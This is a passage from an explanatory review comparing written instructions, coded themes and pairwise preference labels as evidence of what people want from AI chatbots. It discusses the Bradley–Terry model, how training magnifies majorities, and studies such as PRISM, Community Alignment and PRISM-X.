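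1. *Turn each answer into numbers.* An embedding model converts the text into a list of 3,072 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists, but no single number corresponds to an idea that a person would recognise.
2. *Compress the numbers.* A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that has to rebuild each list from a much shorter one. Here the shorter list has 32 positions, called dimensions, and only the four largest values for each answer can differ from zero. With so few values to work with, the network tends to use each dimension for one recurring pattern, such as references to food.
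3. *Describe each dimension.* GPT-4o compares ten answers that score highest on a dimension with ten random answers that score zero, and describes what only the first group has in common. It does this three times. One result was "mentions cultural food as important to identity".
4. *Test the descriptions.* Using only the description, another model judges 100 answers that score highly on the dimension and 100 that score zero. The F1 score of these judgements is called fidelity. The researchers keep the description with the highest fidelity and drop the theme if the score is below 0.50.
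5. *Code the answers.* A third model decides whether each theme is present in each answer, which produces a table of yeses and noes.

The researchers also removed themes about writing style, such as very short answers, which left 26 themes for race, 27 for gender and 28 for sexual orientation. Median fidelity was 0.78. A person checked 24 of the descriptions and judged 22 accurate.

Fidelity measures how well a sentence describes a dimension, not whether the theme matters to anyone or how accurately the last step codes the answers. To check the coding, Wang and colleagues compared the model's codes with human codes on 100 answers for each of 24 themes. The median kappa was 0.65 overall, 0.77 for race, 0.67 for sexual orientation and 0.54 for gender. These scores are respectable, but a researcher who wanted to report percentages would still need the correction for sensitivity and specificity,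 or one of the newer methods.

The method also misses rarer subjects. A manual review of 100 answers about race found that 5% mentioned discrimination and 5% mentioned racial privilege, but neither subject had its own theme. Raising the number of dimensions from 32 to 64 recovered many of the missing subjects but also produced more overlapping themes. Someone still has to decide how many themes are enough, much as a human team decides when to merge its codes.

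Three older automatic methods did worse on the same answers. One often produced incoherent lists of words, another left out many answers, and the third put most of the answers about race and gender into a few very broad themes. Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to preference labels. To use them on written instructions about chatbots, researchers would also have to record valence, because a theme such as "mentions sounding human" doesn't show whether the writer wants the chatbot to sound human.

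Wang and colleagues present their method as a complement to human coding that helps researchers explore a large set of answers and decide what to read more closely. One theme, not fully belonging to one's racial group, was associated with worse mental and physical health. They propose asking about belonging directly in later surveys, so that the results don't depend on who happens to mention it.

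### Interpretation under supervision

Martinez Montes and colleagues also had models group codes into themes. They ran five combinations of models and sent the most promising result, a set of nine themes, to three evaluators. The strongest theme, "The Team as a Protective Sanctuary", has a shared idea that unites its codes, as Braun and Clarke require. The weakest, "Supportive Organizational Infrastructure and Leadership", is closer to a topic heading. The evaluators gave it the lowest possible score for both its central idea and its boundaries, and suggested merging it into another theme.

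A model can produce at least some themes that experts consider good. But the evaluators saw only the best of five attempts and had no human themes for comparison, so the study cannot show whether a researcher would have done better.

Many qualitative researchers would object that scores like these don't measure what matters. Reflexive analysis relies on the researcher's own experience, as when Ho drew on having employed domestic helpers. A model has never employed or worked for anyone, and on this view it can produce sentences that look like an interpretation without interpreting anything.

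In their best reply, researchers who use models grant most of this. Martinez Montes and colleagues write that models "do not make meaning in the epistemological sense" and that making meaning remains the researcher's role. In the procedure they recommend, people do the first reading and the final writing, and review the model's work at every stage in between. The model's codes and themes are proposals, like a junior colleague's, which the researcher can compare, contest or refine. Each code comes with the passage it is based on, so the researcher can check it. These interviews filled 177 pages of transcripts, and someone working on them alone would otherwise have nobody to suggest a different reading.

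This is a strong reply because it does not require the model to understand anything. A suggestion can lead a researcher to a good interpretation wherever it came from, and she still has to defend that interpretation with evidence from the interviews. But the reply answers the objection only if she stays willing and able to disagree with the model, and there are reasons to worry that she won't. The evaluators noticed how persuasive the model's explanations could be. In the PRISM study, the first human coder saw the model's codes before doing her own full round of coding, and she thought this made her quicker to notice requests for obedience. Seeing the codes may also have influenced her in ways she did not notice.

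A researcher who reads the passages a model cites for each theme can reject the themes they don't support, but those passages will not lead her to themes the model missed. She can guard against missed themes by reading the responses before she uses a model. The same PRISM coder first read all the responses and wrote her own codes for 400 of them. A researcher can also check a random sample afterwards for themes missing from the model's list. When Wang and colleagues did this with 100 answers about sexual orientation, they found that 9% mentioned dating, which none of their themes covered.

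## What preference labels record and what can be recovered from them

Preference labels need no coding. A person picks one of two replies, and a statistical model turns thousands of such choices into a way of scoring any reply. Each choice records only part of what the person wants, and developers lose more of it when they average the choices and train a model on the result.

### The Bradley–Terry model

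Reward models commonly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two replies to the same prompt, a and b, the chance that a person prefers a is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))),

where r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of the two replies. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between them. If the rewards are equal, each reply wins half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better reply a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The formula also works backwards. If a wins a share P of the comparisons, the gap is ln(P / (1 − P)), so a reply that wins 80% of the time has a reward about 1.39 higher than its rival's.

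Developers adjust the reward model until its rewards make people's actual choices as probable as possible. As Liu and colleagues point out, the choices can only determine differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every reply to a prompt would not change the probabilities. The rewards therefore show which reply is better, but not whether either is good. If both replies about the South African president had named the wrong person, someone could still have chosen one of them as the better reply.

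The reward gap also mixes how strongly people feel with how many of them agree. If reply a wins 63% of comparisons, everyone may be nearly indifferent and pick it 63 times out of 100, or 63% of people may always pick a while the other 37% always pick b. The formula gives a gap of about 0.53 in both cases. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs several choices from each person and a record of who made them.

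### What a single choice leaves out

In the South African example, the winning reply was correct, longer than the other and included a reminder to check. The label doesn't show which of these mattered. If other pairs compare a short correct reply with a long wrong one, a reward model can estimate how much people care about each feature on average. But if the correct replies are always longer, the effects of correctness and length can't be separated, however many labels there are.

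Labels also contain no information about a feature on which the two replies don't differ. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, call the features that do differ a dataset's "measurable preferences", and the ones that predict people's choices its "expressed preferences". They compared PRISM with Community Alignment, a dataset whose participants received the same instruction to start conversations about values. The PRISM replies came from 21 models and varied in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model was instructed to write four replies to each prompt that expressed diverse values. Those replies varied more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

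Whoever generates the replies decides, perhaps without meaning to, what other people can vote on. More varied replies would add many missing preferences to the labels, but not all of them. For example, a user may want the company to delete her conversations, but nothing in a reply shows whether it will.

### How 63% can become more than 99%

A thought experiment shows how training can magnify a majority. Among the 1,500 PRISM instructions, the first coder for Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found 131 in favor of a human-like model, 76 against and 22 mixed. Suppose each of the 207 people with a clear view compares a human-like reply with an equally good impersonal one and chooses according to their instruction. They would choose the human-like reply in 131 of the 207 comparisons, or 63%, which gives a reward gap of ln(131/76), or about 0.54.

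The developer then trains the language model on these rewards. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities have changed, multiplied by a number called β. The solution that best balances reward and penalty is

new odds = starting odds × e^(reward gap / β),

where the odds are the chance of a human-like reply divided by the chance of an impersonal one. If the starting model produces both kinds equally often and β is 0.1, the odds rise from 1 to (131/76)^10, or about 232. The trained model sounds human 99.6% of the time. The starting model still matters. If it had sounded human only 1% of the time, the trained model would do so about 70% of the time.

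Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that under both RLHF and DPO, if a share p of people prefer one of two replies, the trained model produces that reply with a probability proportional to its starting probability times p^(1/β). They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises p to between the 10th and the 100th power. In their example, β is 0.1 and 80% of people prefer one reply, and the trained model gives that reply 99.9999% of the time.

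The thought experiment leaves out most of the PRISM respondents, the 1,271 whose instructions did not mention human-likeness. They would vote too, and the table shows what happens if they and the 22 people with mixed views choose at random.

| Who chooses | Human-like reply wins | Reward gap | Human-like replies after training, β = 0.1 | Human-like replies after training, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
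| The 207 people with a clear view | 63.3% | 0.54 | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| All 1,500, with the other 1,293 choosing at random | 51.8% | 0.07 | 68% | 99.9% |

With the heavier penalty, the result depends greatly on people who wrote nothing about the subject. With the lighter one, a majority of less than 52% is enough to make the model sound human nearly every time.

The formula describes the ideal end of training, which a real model may not reach, but variety also falls in practice. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model with DPO and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor, it often gave the doctor the same name.

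Magnifying the majority preference can be useful when disagreement is mostly noise. In HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of choices about helpful and harmless replies, raters disagree 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably noise. Anonymous labels look the same whether the minority votes are mostly careless clicks or reflect a real difference in taste. In the first case, a model that always follows the majority makes fewer mistakes, but in the second it fails to serve the people who hold the minority view.

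Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into one part that keeps the model close to its starting point and another that preserves variety. At one setting, if the starting model favors no reply over another, each reply's frequency would match its share of the vote. They found that quality starts to fall when the variety setting is high, so they recommend a compromise.

For human-likeness, however, matching the vote would serve people worse than following the majority. A model that sounded human in a random 63% of its replies would give people the kind of reply they chose only about 53% of the time (0.63² + 0.37²), compared with 63% for a model that always sounded human. Neither would satisfy someone who finds human-sounding chatbots creepy, because she wants every reply she gets to sound impersonal. To give her that, the developer needs to know which users share her preference.

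### Losses in the label and losses in averaging

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that preferences as complex and contradictory as those in PRISM are unlikely to fit into a single reward signal. The thought experiment supports this, but the loss occurs after the labels are collected. If each label comes with an identifier for the person, the 207 labels fully record the disagreement. The reward model retains the size of the majority but not who belonged to it, and training then removes most of the minority's influence.

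This loss can also happen with written feedback. A developer could read all 1,500 instructions, see that more people want a human-like model than reject one, and make the model sound human for everyone. The 76 people who objected would be no better off than if they had only clicked on the response they preferred.

One alternative is a reward model for each person. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, describes a common design, in which everyone shares the same set of features but each user has their own weights:

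reward for user i = (user i's weights) · (features of the reply to this prompt).

The dot means the model multiplies each feature by the user's weight for it and adds the results. In the thought experiment, the 131 people would have a positive weight on human-likeness and the 76 a negative one, so the same reply could score well for one person and badly for another.

According to Kang, some studies find that personal reward models do better than a single shared one, while others find that the shared one often matches or beats them. Kang proves that, under certain assumptions, personal models learn efficiently only if users are diverse enough that their weights together cover every direction that could change which reply is best. For example, if everyone who values humour values brevity just as much, a model cannot use their choices to distinguish the two preferences.

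The form of the question also limits what a label records. A rating gives some indication of how strong a preference is, though people use rating scales differently, and a "no preference" button separates indifference from a slight preference. Analysts can discard information that the dataset contains. PRISM participants ranked up to four replies to each prompt, but Movva and colleagues used only the best and worst to predict participants' choices and treated the rest as ties.

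Binary comparisons can capture the difference between what a model should do by default and what it should do when asked, contrary to another claim by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale. For example, a person who wants a model to sound human only when she requests it might pick the plain reply to "What causes hay fever?" and the chatty reply to "Talk to me like a friend. What causes hay fever?" The reward model receives the prompt as well as the reply, so it can learn to reward chattiness only after such a request.

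However, she can state her rule in one sentence, while a reward model has to infer it from many pairs, including some in which people make the request. The labels will not contain her rules about situations that never come up, so a rule like "Never recommend anything illegal" is hard to learn from conversations about recipes.

Movva and colleagues found little sign that current datasets contain many preferences that depend on the prompt. They predicted people's choices with and without information about the prompt, and scored the predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Including the prompt raised the average AUC from 0.717 to 0.726 at best. The gain was larger on HH-RLHF, from 0.647 to 0.674. Conditional preferences may be rare in these conversations, or the simple methods may have missed them. The replies also often reveal what the prompt asked for, so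 the prompt itself may add little information.

### The case for labels

Preference labels are quick to give, and so many people can give them that a developer can collect enough to estimate small differences between replies. A label also records which button a person pressed, which nobody has to interpret, whereas two coders reading a written comment may disagree about whether "be straight with me" is a request for accuracy or for bluntness.

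People also don't need to write well to label replies, and their labels can reflect preferences they would never think to write down. Movva and colleagues found that in PRISM, replies consisting only of "yes" had a win rate 32 percentage points lower than other replies of similar length. Someone describing an ideal assistant in two to five sentences would probably not think to say that its replies should be longer than one word.

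Labels also record what people choose when two things they want conflict. People can ask for both truthfulness and politeness. Their choice between a blunt, accurate reply and a gentle, vague one shows which they would give up, while an instruction that lists both does not.

That advantage depends on whether the person can judge the replies. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked the facts in a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations and found two in which the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. A reward model would count these choices in favor of everything in the winning replies, including the mistakes. Yet truthfulness was the most common request in the written instructions. Here the instructions are the better guide to what people want, because people can ask for accuracy without knowing the right answer.

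### From choices to principles

A reward model can predict which reply people will prefer without showing why. Researchers have tried several methods for describing in words what the labels contain. Constitutional AI gives a model principles for judging replies. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does the reverse, giving a model people's judgements and looking for a short list of principles that would reproduce them.

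A language model first reads individual pairs along with the person's choice and proposes principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each principle to the whole dataset, and the method keeps those that improve predictions of people's choices.

To test their method, Findeis and colleagues reversed people's choices in a standard dataset, so that the worse reply was always marked as preferred. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices when it used its own judgement, and with 66% when it used principles drawn from 65 other pairs. The method had found rules that the model would not otherwise have followed.

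The researchers also looked at a group of PRISM participants from one region who ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually highly. The recovered principles suggested that these people liked concise replies. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on 30 pairs, and the researchers tested the principles on the same 30. They warn that different lists of principles may fit a set of choices equally well, and that people may not have used any of them.

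### What's In My Human Feedback?

Movva and colleagues approached the same problem with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Wang and colleagues used to find themes in written answers. They used it to look for recurring differences between replies.

1. *Find how the replies differ.* An embedding model converts each reply in a pair to a list of numbers, and the researchers subtract one list from the other. The autoencoder compresses the result into 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. The sign of a feature shows which reply has more of it.
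2. *Describe the features.* GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and writes a short description of what separates the replies, such as "uses emojis". It does this five times with different examples. A smaller model applies each description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the one that best matches the feature's values. They drop features with no statistically reliable match.
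3. *Relate the features to the choices.* A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning, after allowing for the difference in length.

The last step is essentially the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward gap made up of a named feature and reply length. The other two steps do not use the labels, so a developer can check what a set of replies can be used to measure before paying anyone to compare them.

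The researchers applied the method to seven datasets: PRISM, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, LMArena, Reddit, PKU-SafeRLHF and the mixture of choices used to train the Tulu 3 models. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors type their own prompts and vote between two models. The Reddit dataset treats upvotes on comments as choices, and PKU-SafeRLHF concerns safety. The researchers tried to remove questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, and removed prompts not in English.

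A few features carried much of the information that a reward model could use. Across five of the datasets, the published AUC scores average 0.672 for predictions from the features alone and 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. On average, the features gave 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, with 93% for LMArena and 77% for PRISM but only 30% for HH-RLHF.

These percentages are relative to a reward model that is itself far from perfect, so they do not mean that the features explain 67% of people's reasons. The method is also poorly suited to finding a preference for truth, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether a statement is correct. This preference, which half of the PRISM respondents wrote down, could therefore influence many choices without appearing among the features.

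### Balance, refusals and other preferences

The table lists some of the features. The change in win rate is a reply's win rate when it has more of the feature than the other reply, minus its win rate when it has less, in percentage points and at the same length.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer of several sentences instead of refusing or barely responding | +44 | 23% |
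| PRISM | Will not express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions rather than uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 22% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
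| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

The PRISM results show that pooled labels can record a fairly subtle preference. On controversial subjects, people tended to vote against replies that declined to take any position and replies that stated firm opinions. Movva and colleagues conclude that people wanted the model to engage, but with balance. Many people asked for much the same thing in writing, telling the model to present several viewpoints.

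The votes against refusals on LMArena are more troubling. The researchers read the pairs with the highest values of this feature and found that the losing reply had usually refused a toxic request, while the winner had often complied. To test how such votes affect a reward model, they reversed up to 1,000 of these labels and retrained it. Its accuracy on a safety test, where guessing scores 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss in its other abilities.

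In the PRISM instructions, by contrast, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale counted 106 people who asked for guardrails and 38 who opposed them. The LMArena voters were different people who had typed their own requests, so this difference doesn't prove that people write one thing and choose another. A person could also consistently want chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and still vote against a refusal of her own request, because the instruction applies to everyone, including people she doesn't trust, while the vote is about one reply to her. A developer who trains on the votes alone will learn only how people want their own requests answered.

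Preferences also reversed between datasets. Replies with flippant jokes were more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely on HH-RLHF. Developers often train one reward model on several datasets, so it averages preferences across settings as well as people.

Movva and colleagues compared their method with an older one, Inverse Constitutional AI, by taking the top ten features or principles from each for five datasets. When they controlled for the others, 43 of the 50 from their own method reliably predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI, which also missed the preference for unsafe replies on LMArena. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to find broader principles, and some of these still added information when the researchers combined the two lists. Because the researchers were testing their own method, an independent comparison would be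 useful.

### Why a recovered feature is not yet a reason

Community Alignment includes some participants' written explanations of their choices. The method never used these explanations, so Movva and colleagues could check its features against them. For 5,000 choices, a language model judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the four most active features. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. In one match, the feature was the use of lists, and a person who had asked about a bike tour wrote that the list format made the route easier to understand.

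The 27-point difference is good evidence that the features often concern things people noticed, but weaker evidence that they are people's reasons. The judging model was told to ignore direction, so "I liked the list" and "I hated the list" would both have matched. In about 40% of cases, the explanation mentioned none of the four features.

Replies that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, probably because they answered a question the participants had not asked. When someone asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the losing reply told them to rent or buy second-hand for the planet's sake. Another person wanted help building a website and got advice about renewable energy. The lower win rate does not necessarily mean that the participants did not care about the environment, especially as three-quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the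 left.

A reward model might not make that distinction. It can learn that sustainability lowers the reward and penalize the topic even when someone asks how to reduce her household's emissions. Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature that does not cause people's choices. Developers should therefore treat the correlation as a warning about the model, even if it is weak evidence about the participants.

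The short descriptions can mislead too. One PRISM feature, "neutral, impersonal tone; avoids first-person opinions", has a win rate 5 points higher, while a similar one, "avoids personal opinions; uses a neutral, informational tone", has a win rate 8 points lower. The smaller effect may be noise, but the two features could also differ in ways the descriptions don't capture. Movva and colleagues treat a description as a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values.

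*Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how strongly people's choices in PRISM favour various traits, with positive scores for traits that people tend to choose. Being more verbose scores highest, at 0.26, and being more concise scores lowest, at −0.23. Yet some PRISM respondents asked in writing for concise answers. They may like the idea of shorter replies but prefer longer ones when they see them, or they may have chosen longer replies for the extra information, despite the length. In the second case, a developer who rewarded length itself would not be giving them what they wanted.

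The scores also show that the thought experiment about human-likeness was too simple. PRISM participants tended to choose replies that were friendlier (0.09) and more empathetic (0.10), but also more formal (0.17). A person who asks for a human-like chatbot might want it to be warm but formal. A single vote between a "human" and an "impersonal" reply would not reveal this preference, but votes on enough pairs that vary warmth and formality separately could.

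Many PRISM instructions tell the model to admit when it isn't sure. In *Feedback Forensics*, acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scores −0.01, so the choices hardly favour or oppose it. Movva and colleagues found that replies that expressed uncertainty *instead of answering* had a win rate 10 points lower. Both results are compatible with the instructions, because people who want a model to admit ignorance do not necessarily want it to hedge when it could have answered. We also can't tell from a label whether they thought the uncertainty was justified.

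Recovered features are most useful for deciding what to investigate. They can show a developer how the replies people chose between differed, which traits were associated with winning, and which labels might teach a model something harmful. Testing whether a trait caused a choice requires an experiment. A researcher could write two versions of the outfit advice that differ only in one sentence about sustainability, and do the same for a question about household emissions. If the sentence reduced votes only for the outfit advice, people were objecting to its irrelevance. Asking people why they chose a reply would be quicker, provided their explanations are accurate.

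## Studies that collect both choices and written reasons

Studies that collect both choices and stated preferences from the same people provide the most direct test of whether people choose what they say they want. Comparing the LMArena voters who voted against refusals with the PRISM respondents who asked for guardrails cannot show this, because they were different people.

Some of these studies ask people to explain a particular choice, such as why they preferred the second reply. Others ask for something more general, such as an instruction for all future conversations or a ranking of what matters.

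### Fifty people and 16 emails

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people who regularly handle work email when they would want AI to help write a reply. Participants imagined being a project manager at a large technology company. They read descriptions of two emails, chose the one they would rather have AI help with, and wrote why. Each person did this 15 times, which produced 750 choices, each with a written justification.

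There were 16 emails, one for each combination of four features: urgent or not, hard or easy to answer, from an important or a less important sender, and routine or new. At the end, participants ranked the four features by importance and answered an open question about the factors they had considered.

The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into a score for each email, then correlated the scores with the features. The correlation was 0.60 for effort and about zero for urgency. The correlations for the sender's importance and for whether the email was routine were both 0.24, which could be due to chance. But when participants ranked the features from 1 (most important) to 4, urgency came first with an average rank of 2.06, and effort came second with 2.18.

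Surprisingly, urgency, which participants placed first, did not predict their choices at all. But they placed the feature that best predicted their choices a very close second, so Lai and colleagues' description of the result as a "complete preference inversion" is too strong. Lai and colleagues conclude that developers should learn from what users do instead of asking them.

The emails themselves may be part of the reason. With one email for each combination, anything else unusual about an email affects the result. Two of the four easy, non-urgent emails asked for a short piece of writing, such as a paragraph about a project's architecture. None of the easy, urgent ones did; they asked for things like a yes or no, or for a file to be sent again, which leave little writing for AI to help with. Also, with only 16 emails, a correlation of zero has a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.5.

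Averaging could also hide an effect. If one participant always wants help with urgent emails and another always wants to write those herself, both can truthfully rank urgency first, but their choices cancel out in the average. The ranking question covered how much each feature mattered but not the direction of its effect.

Lai and colleagues then tested how well different weights for the four features predicted the choices. Weights based on the ranking, with 40% for urgency and 30% for effort, predicted 57.7% of choices. Equal weights predicted 58.9%, and weights based on the choices themselves, with 55% for effort and none for urgency, predicted 61.3%. The best weights predicted only 27 more of the 750 choices than the worst, and they had an advantage because they were based on those same choices.

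Even those weights predicted 39% of the choices incorrectly, so the four features left out much of what influenced people. In their written answers to the final survey, 28% of participants mentioned whether they already had the information needed for the reply, which the researchers had not included as a feature.

### Counting the reasons

A language model coded the written answers. It developed codes from 150 of the justifications, organised them into a codebook and applied it to all 750, then did the same with the 50 later reflections. The researchers reviewed its work at each stage but report no score for its agreement with independent human coders, so the percentages could be too high or too low.

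The model coded urgency in 20.3% of the justifications and 66% of the reflections. Lai and colleagues suggest that people reconstructed their reasons afterwards. Urgent emails are stressful and easy to remember, and a deadline sounds like a more professional reason than wanting to avoid the effort.

But much of the increase comes from counting choices for the justifications and people for the reflections. Someone who cited urgency in three of her 15 justifications, which is about the average rate, could still name it as a factor at the end. The final question also invited a list, with "factor1, factor2, factor3" as the sample answer. The reflections averaged 2.8 codes each, compared with 1.03 for the justifications. As a share of all codes, urgency rose only from 20% to 23%.

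The codebook also divided effort among several codes. Participants wrote that an email was complex enough to need AI in 14.7% of justifications, and that one was too simple to need it in 12.8%. Both reasons are about effort, and since few justifications received more than one code, together they cover about 27%, more than urgency. In the reflections, separate codes covered effort (32%), complexity (26%) and length (18%). Between 32% and 76% of participants could have mentioned at least one of these, depending on how much the codes overlapped, so a merged count is needed to tell whether participants understated effort.

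The data would allow a more direct check of each justification against the choice it explains. People who cited urgency were probably describing their choices accurately if they usually picked the more urgent email, and probably not if they often picked the less urgent one. Two emails drawn at random from the 16 differ in urgency about half the time, so there should be plenty of cases to examine.

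### Ratings and written profiles in PRISM-X

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personalised models on people whose ratings and written instructions they already had. In September 2025, about two years after the original study, 530 of the 1,500 PRISM participants returned. Each of them talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- *Base.* Llama 3.1, a small open model, without further training.
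- *Pooled ratings.* The same model, trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings.
- *Personal ratings.* The same model, trained on the same ratings, with a short set of numbers learned for each participant that adjusts its replies to that person.
- *Written profile.* A Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt. Some participants got a model that knew only demographic facts such as their age and employment. Others got one that also had a summary by GPT-4o, based on their demographics, written instruction, conversations and ratings.

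Participants chose their favourite after seeing one reply from each model, then continued all four conversations and rated them from 0 to 100.

| Model | Chosen as favourite after the first reply | Final rating compared with base |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base | 22.0% | – |
| Written profile | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on everyone's ratings. Adapting the model to each person added only about 1.5 points.

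The study compared models trained on ratings with models prompted with either demographics or a summary that mixed demographics, written instructions, conversations and ratings. No model received the written instructions alone, so these results don't show whether ratings work better than written instructions. The method also differed, since some models were trained on the information and others read it in a prompt. Kirk and colleagues note that prompting probably works better with more capable models than the ones they used.

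Models with the GPT-4o summary had an average rating of 59, about the same as the base model. Those with only demographics averaged 52, and the model trained on personal ratings averaged 65. The extra information seems to have helped, but we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from people's own instructions.

Length accounts for much of the difference too. The written-profile models' first replies averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 355 for the two models trained on ratings. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. After Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, participants were no longer significantly less likely to choose the written-profile models than the base model. The model trained on personal ratings kept a significant advantage.

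Participants also judged the models with choices and ratings, the kind of feedback that the two most popular models had been trained on. They might have ranked the models differently if asked which one best followed their written instructions. A fair test would adapt one copy of a model using only the instructions and another using only the ratings, by the same method and with replies of similar length. Participants would then judge how much they liked each copy and how well it followed the instructions.

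The study does show that people's general wishes are fairly stable. When people reread the instruction they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, but 47% chose to edit it. The average edit changed 121 characters, about half the length of a typical PRISM instruction, although Kirk and colleagues call the edits small. People apparently still agreed with what they had written but wanted to add to it or reword it.

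### Simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the part of each participant, using the person's demographics, written instruction and description of their values. This part of the study comes closest to testing whether people's words predict their choices.

When GPT-4o read a participant's four conversations, it identified the participant's favourite model 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it held its own conversations with the models, its favourite matched the participant's 32.3% of the time. It predicted the models' overall popularity much better. Its scores for the four models had a correlation of at least 0.98 with those from human rankings, although in one version it reversed the top two.

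The low accuracy for individuals could mean that people's words are a poor predictor of which conversation they will prefer, or that GPT-4o used the words badly. GPT-4o favored the first conversation over the last, ranking the first one best 33.8% of the time and the last one 15.0%, even though the order was random. When it held its own conversations, those figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. Human participants showed only a slight preference for the last position. Researchers would have to compare this simulator with one that lacked the written instructions to find out what the instructions contributed.

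Participants' own judgements also varied. They both rated and ranked the four conversations at the end of each trial, and the two methods agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time. Less direct signs of preference, such as which model a participant replied to first, matched the stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time. Since even ratings and rankings often disagreed, we should expect some mismatch between people's words and their choices, even if they understand themselves perfectly well.

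### Explanations in Community Alignment

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe the Community Alignment dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They report that 3,603 people in five countries made 233,319 comparisons, each time choosing the best of four replies. The instructions were to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. Participants explained 44% of their choices, giving about 100,000 explanations. One person liked a reply for its "measured advice" and for recognising that children develop at their own pace.

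Human reviewers audited the explanations to check the quality of the annotators' work. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that developers could use the explanations in training. Movva and colleagues later used a model to compare 5,000 of the explanations with the features they had recovered from the choices.

Explanations can also show that someone wanted something that none of the replies offered. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss", and would like a reply that affirms her faith. If all four replies are secular, she can say so in her explanation. This problem may be common. When Zhang and colleagues had 21 models answer everyday questions in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets of four replies included one that reflected traditional values, so they wanted more varied replies for Community Alignment.

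### Rankings, reasons and criteria at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts for which people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. For each prompt, they ranked four replies, explained their choices and rated a set of ready-made criteria, to which they could add their own. OpenAI used the results to look for changes to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave.

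It used the explanations in two ways. In an automated process, a model read rankings and explanations that conflicted with the Spec, proposed changes to it, and kept the ones that improved agreement with people's rankings. In the other, a researcher read the feedback and proposed changes, and a model then judged whether each explanation supported a change, opposed it or didn't address it. This is much like coding for valence, except that most participants had never seen the proposed change.

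The human researcher noticed things that the automated process missed, such as how people want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It acknowledges that turning comments about one conversation into a general rule is "not an exact science".

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tested whether the criteria from this survey could predict choices. Participants had rated each criterion from −10 to 10, with negative numbers for things a model should avoid. For a question about universal basic income, one criterion was that the model should cite real trials of the policy. After removing unclear and irrelevant entries, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. They combined the ratings of these criteria into a score for any reply.

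In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. The reply with the higher score won slightly more than 60% of individual comparisons. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings, the scores predicted which of two replies ranked higher about 75% of the time. Because the replies were new, this is good evidence that the criteria were more than justifications for earlier choices.

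The figure for individual comparisons is hard to interpret because the scores combine many people's criteria, so a participant could follow her own criteria perfectly and still disagree with the score. But 685 participants had also taken part in the original survey and saw prompts they had worked on before. Researchers could score the new replies using each person's own ratings and check whether these predicted that person's choices better than the combined ratings did.

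### When words and choices disagree

Suppose a woman writes that she wants short answers, then chooses a long reply over a short one. Her choice has at least three possible explanations, and each would give a developer a different reason to trust her words or her choice.

A rater who asks for short answers in writing but chooses a long one may be mistaken about what she likes. If she is actually happier with detail, the developer should follow her choice. Or the long reply may have swayed her because it looked thorough or had a flattering tone, even though the short one would have helped her more. In that case, her written request is the better guide. She may also want short answers most of the time but a long one to this question, in which case the developer should follow the written request as a default and allow exceptions.

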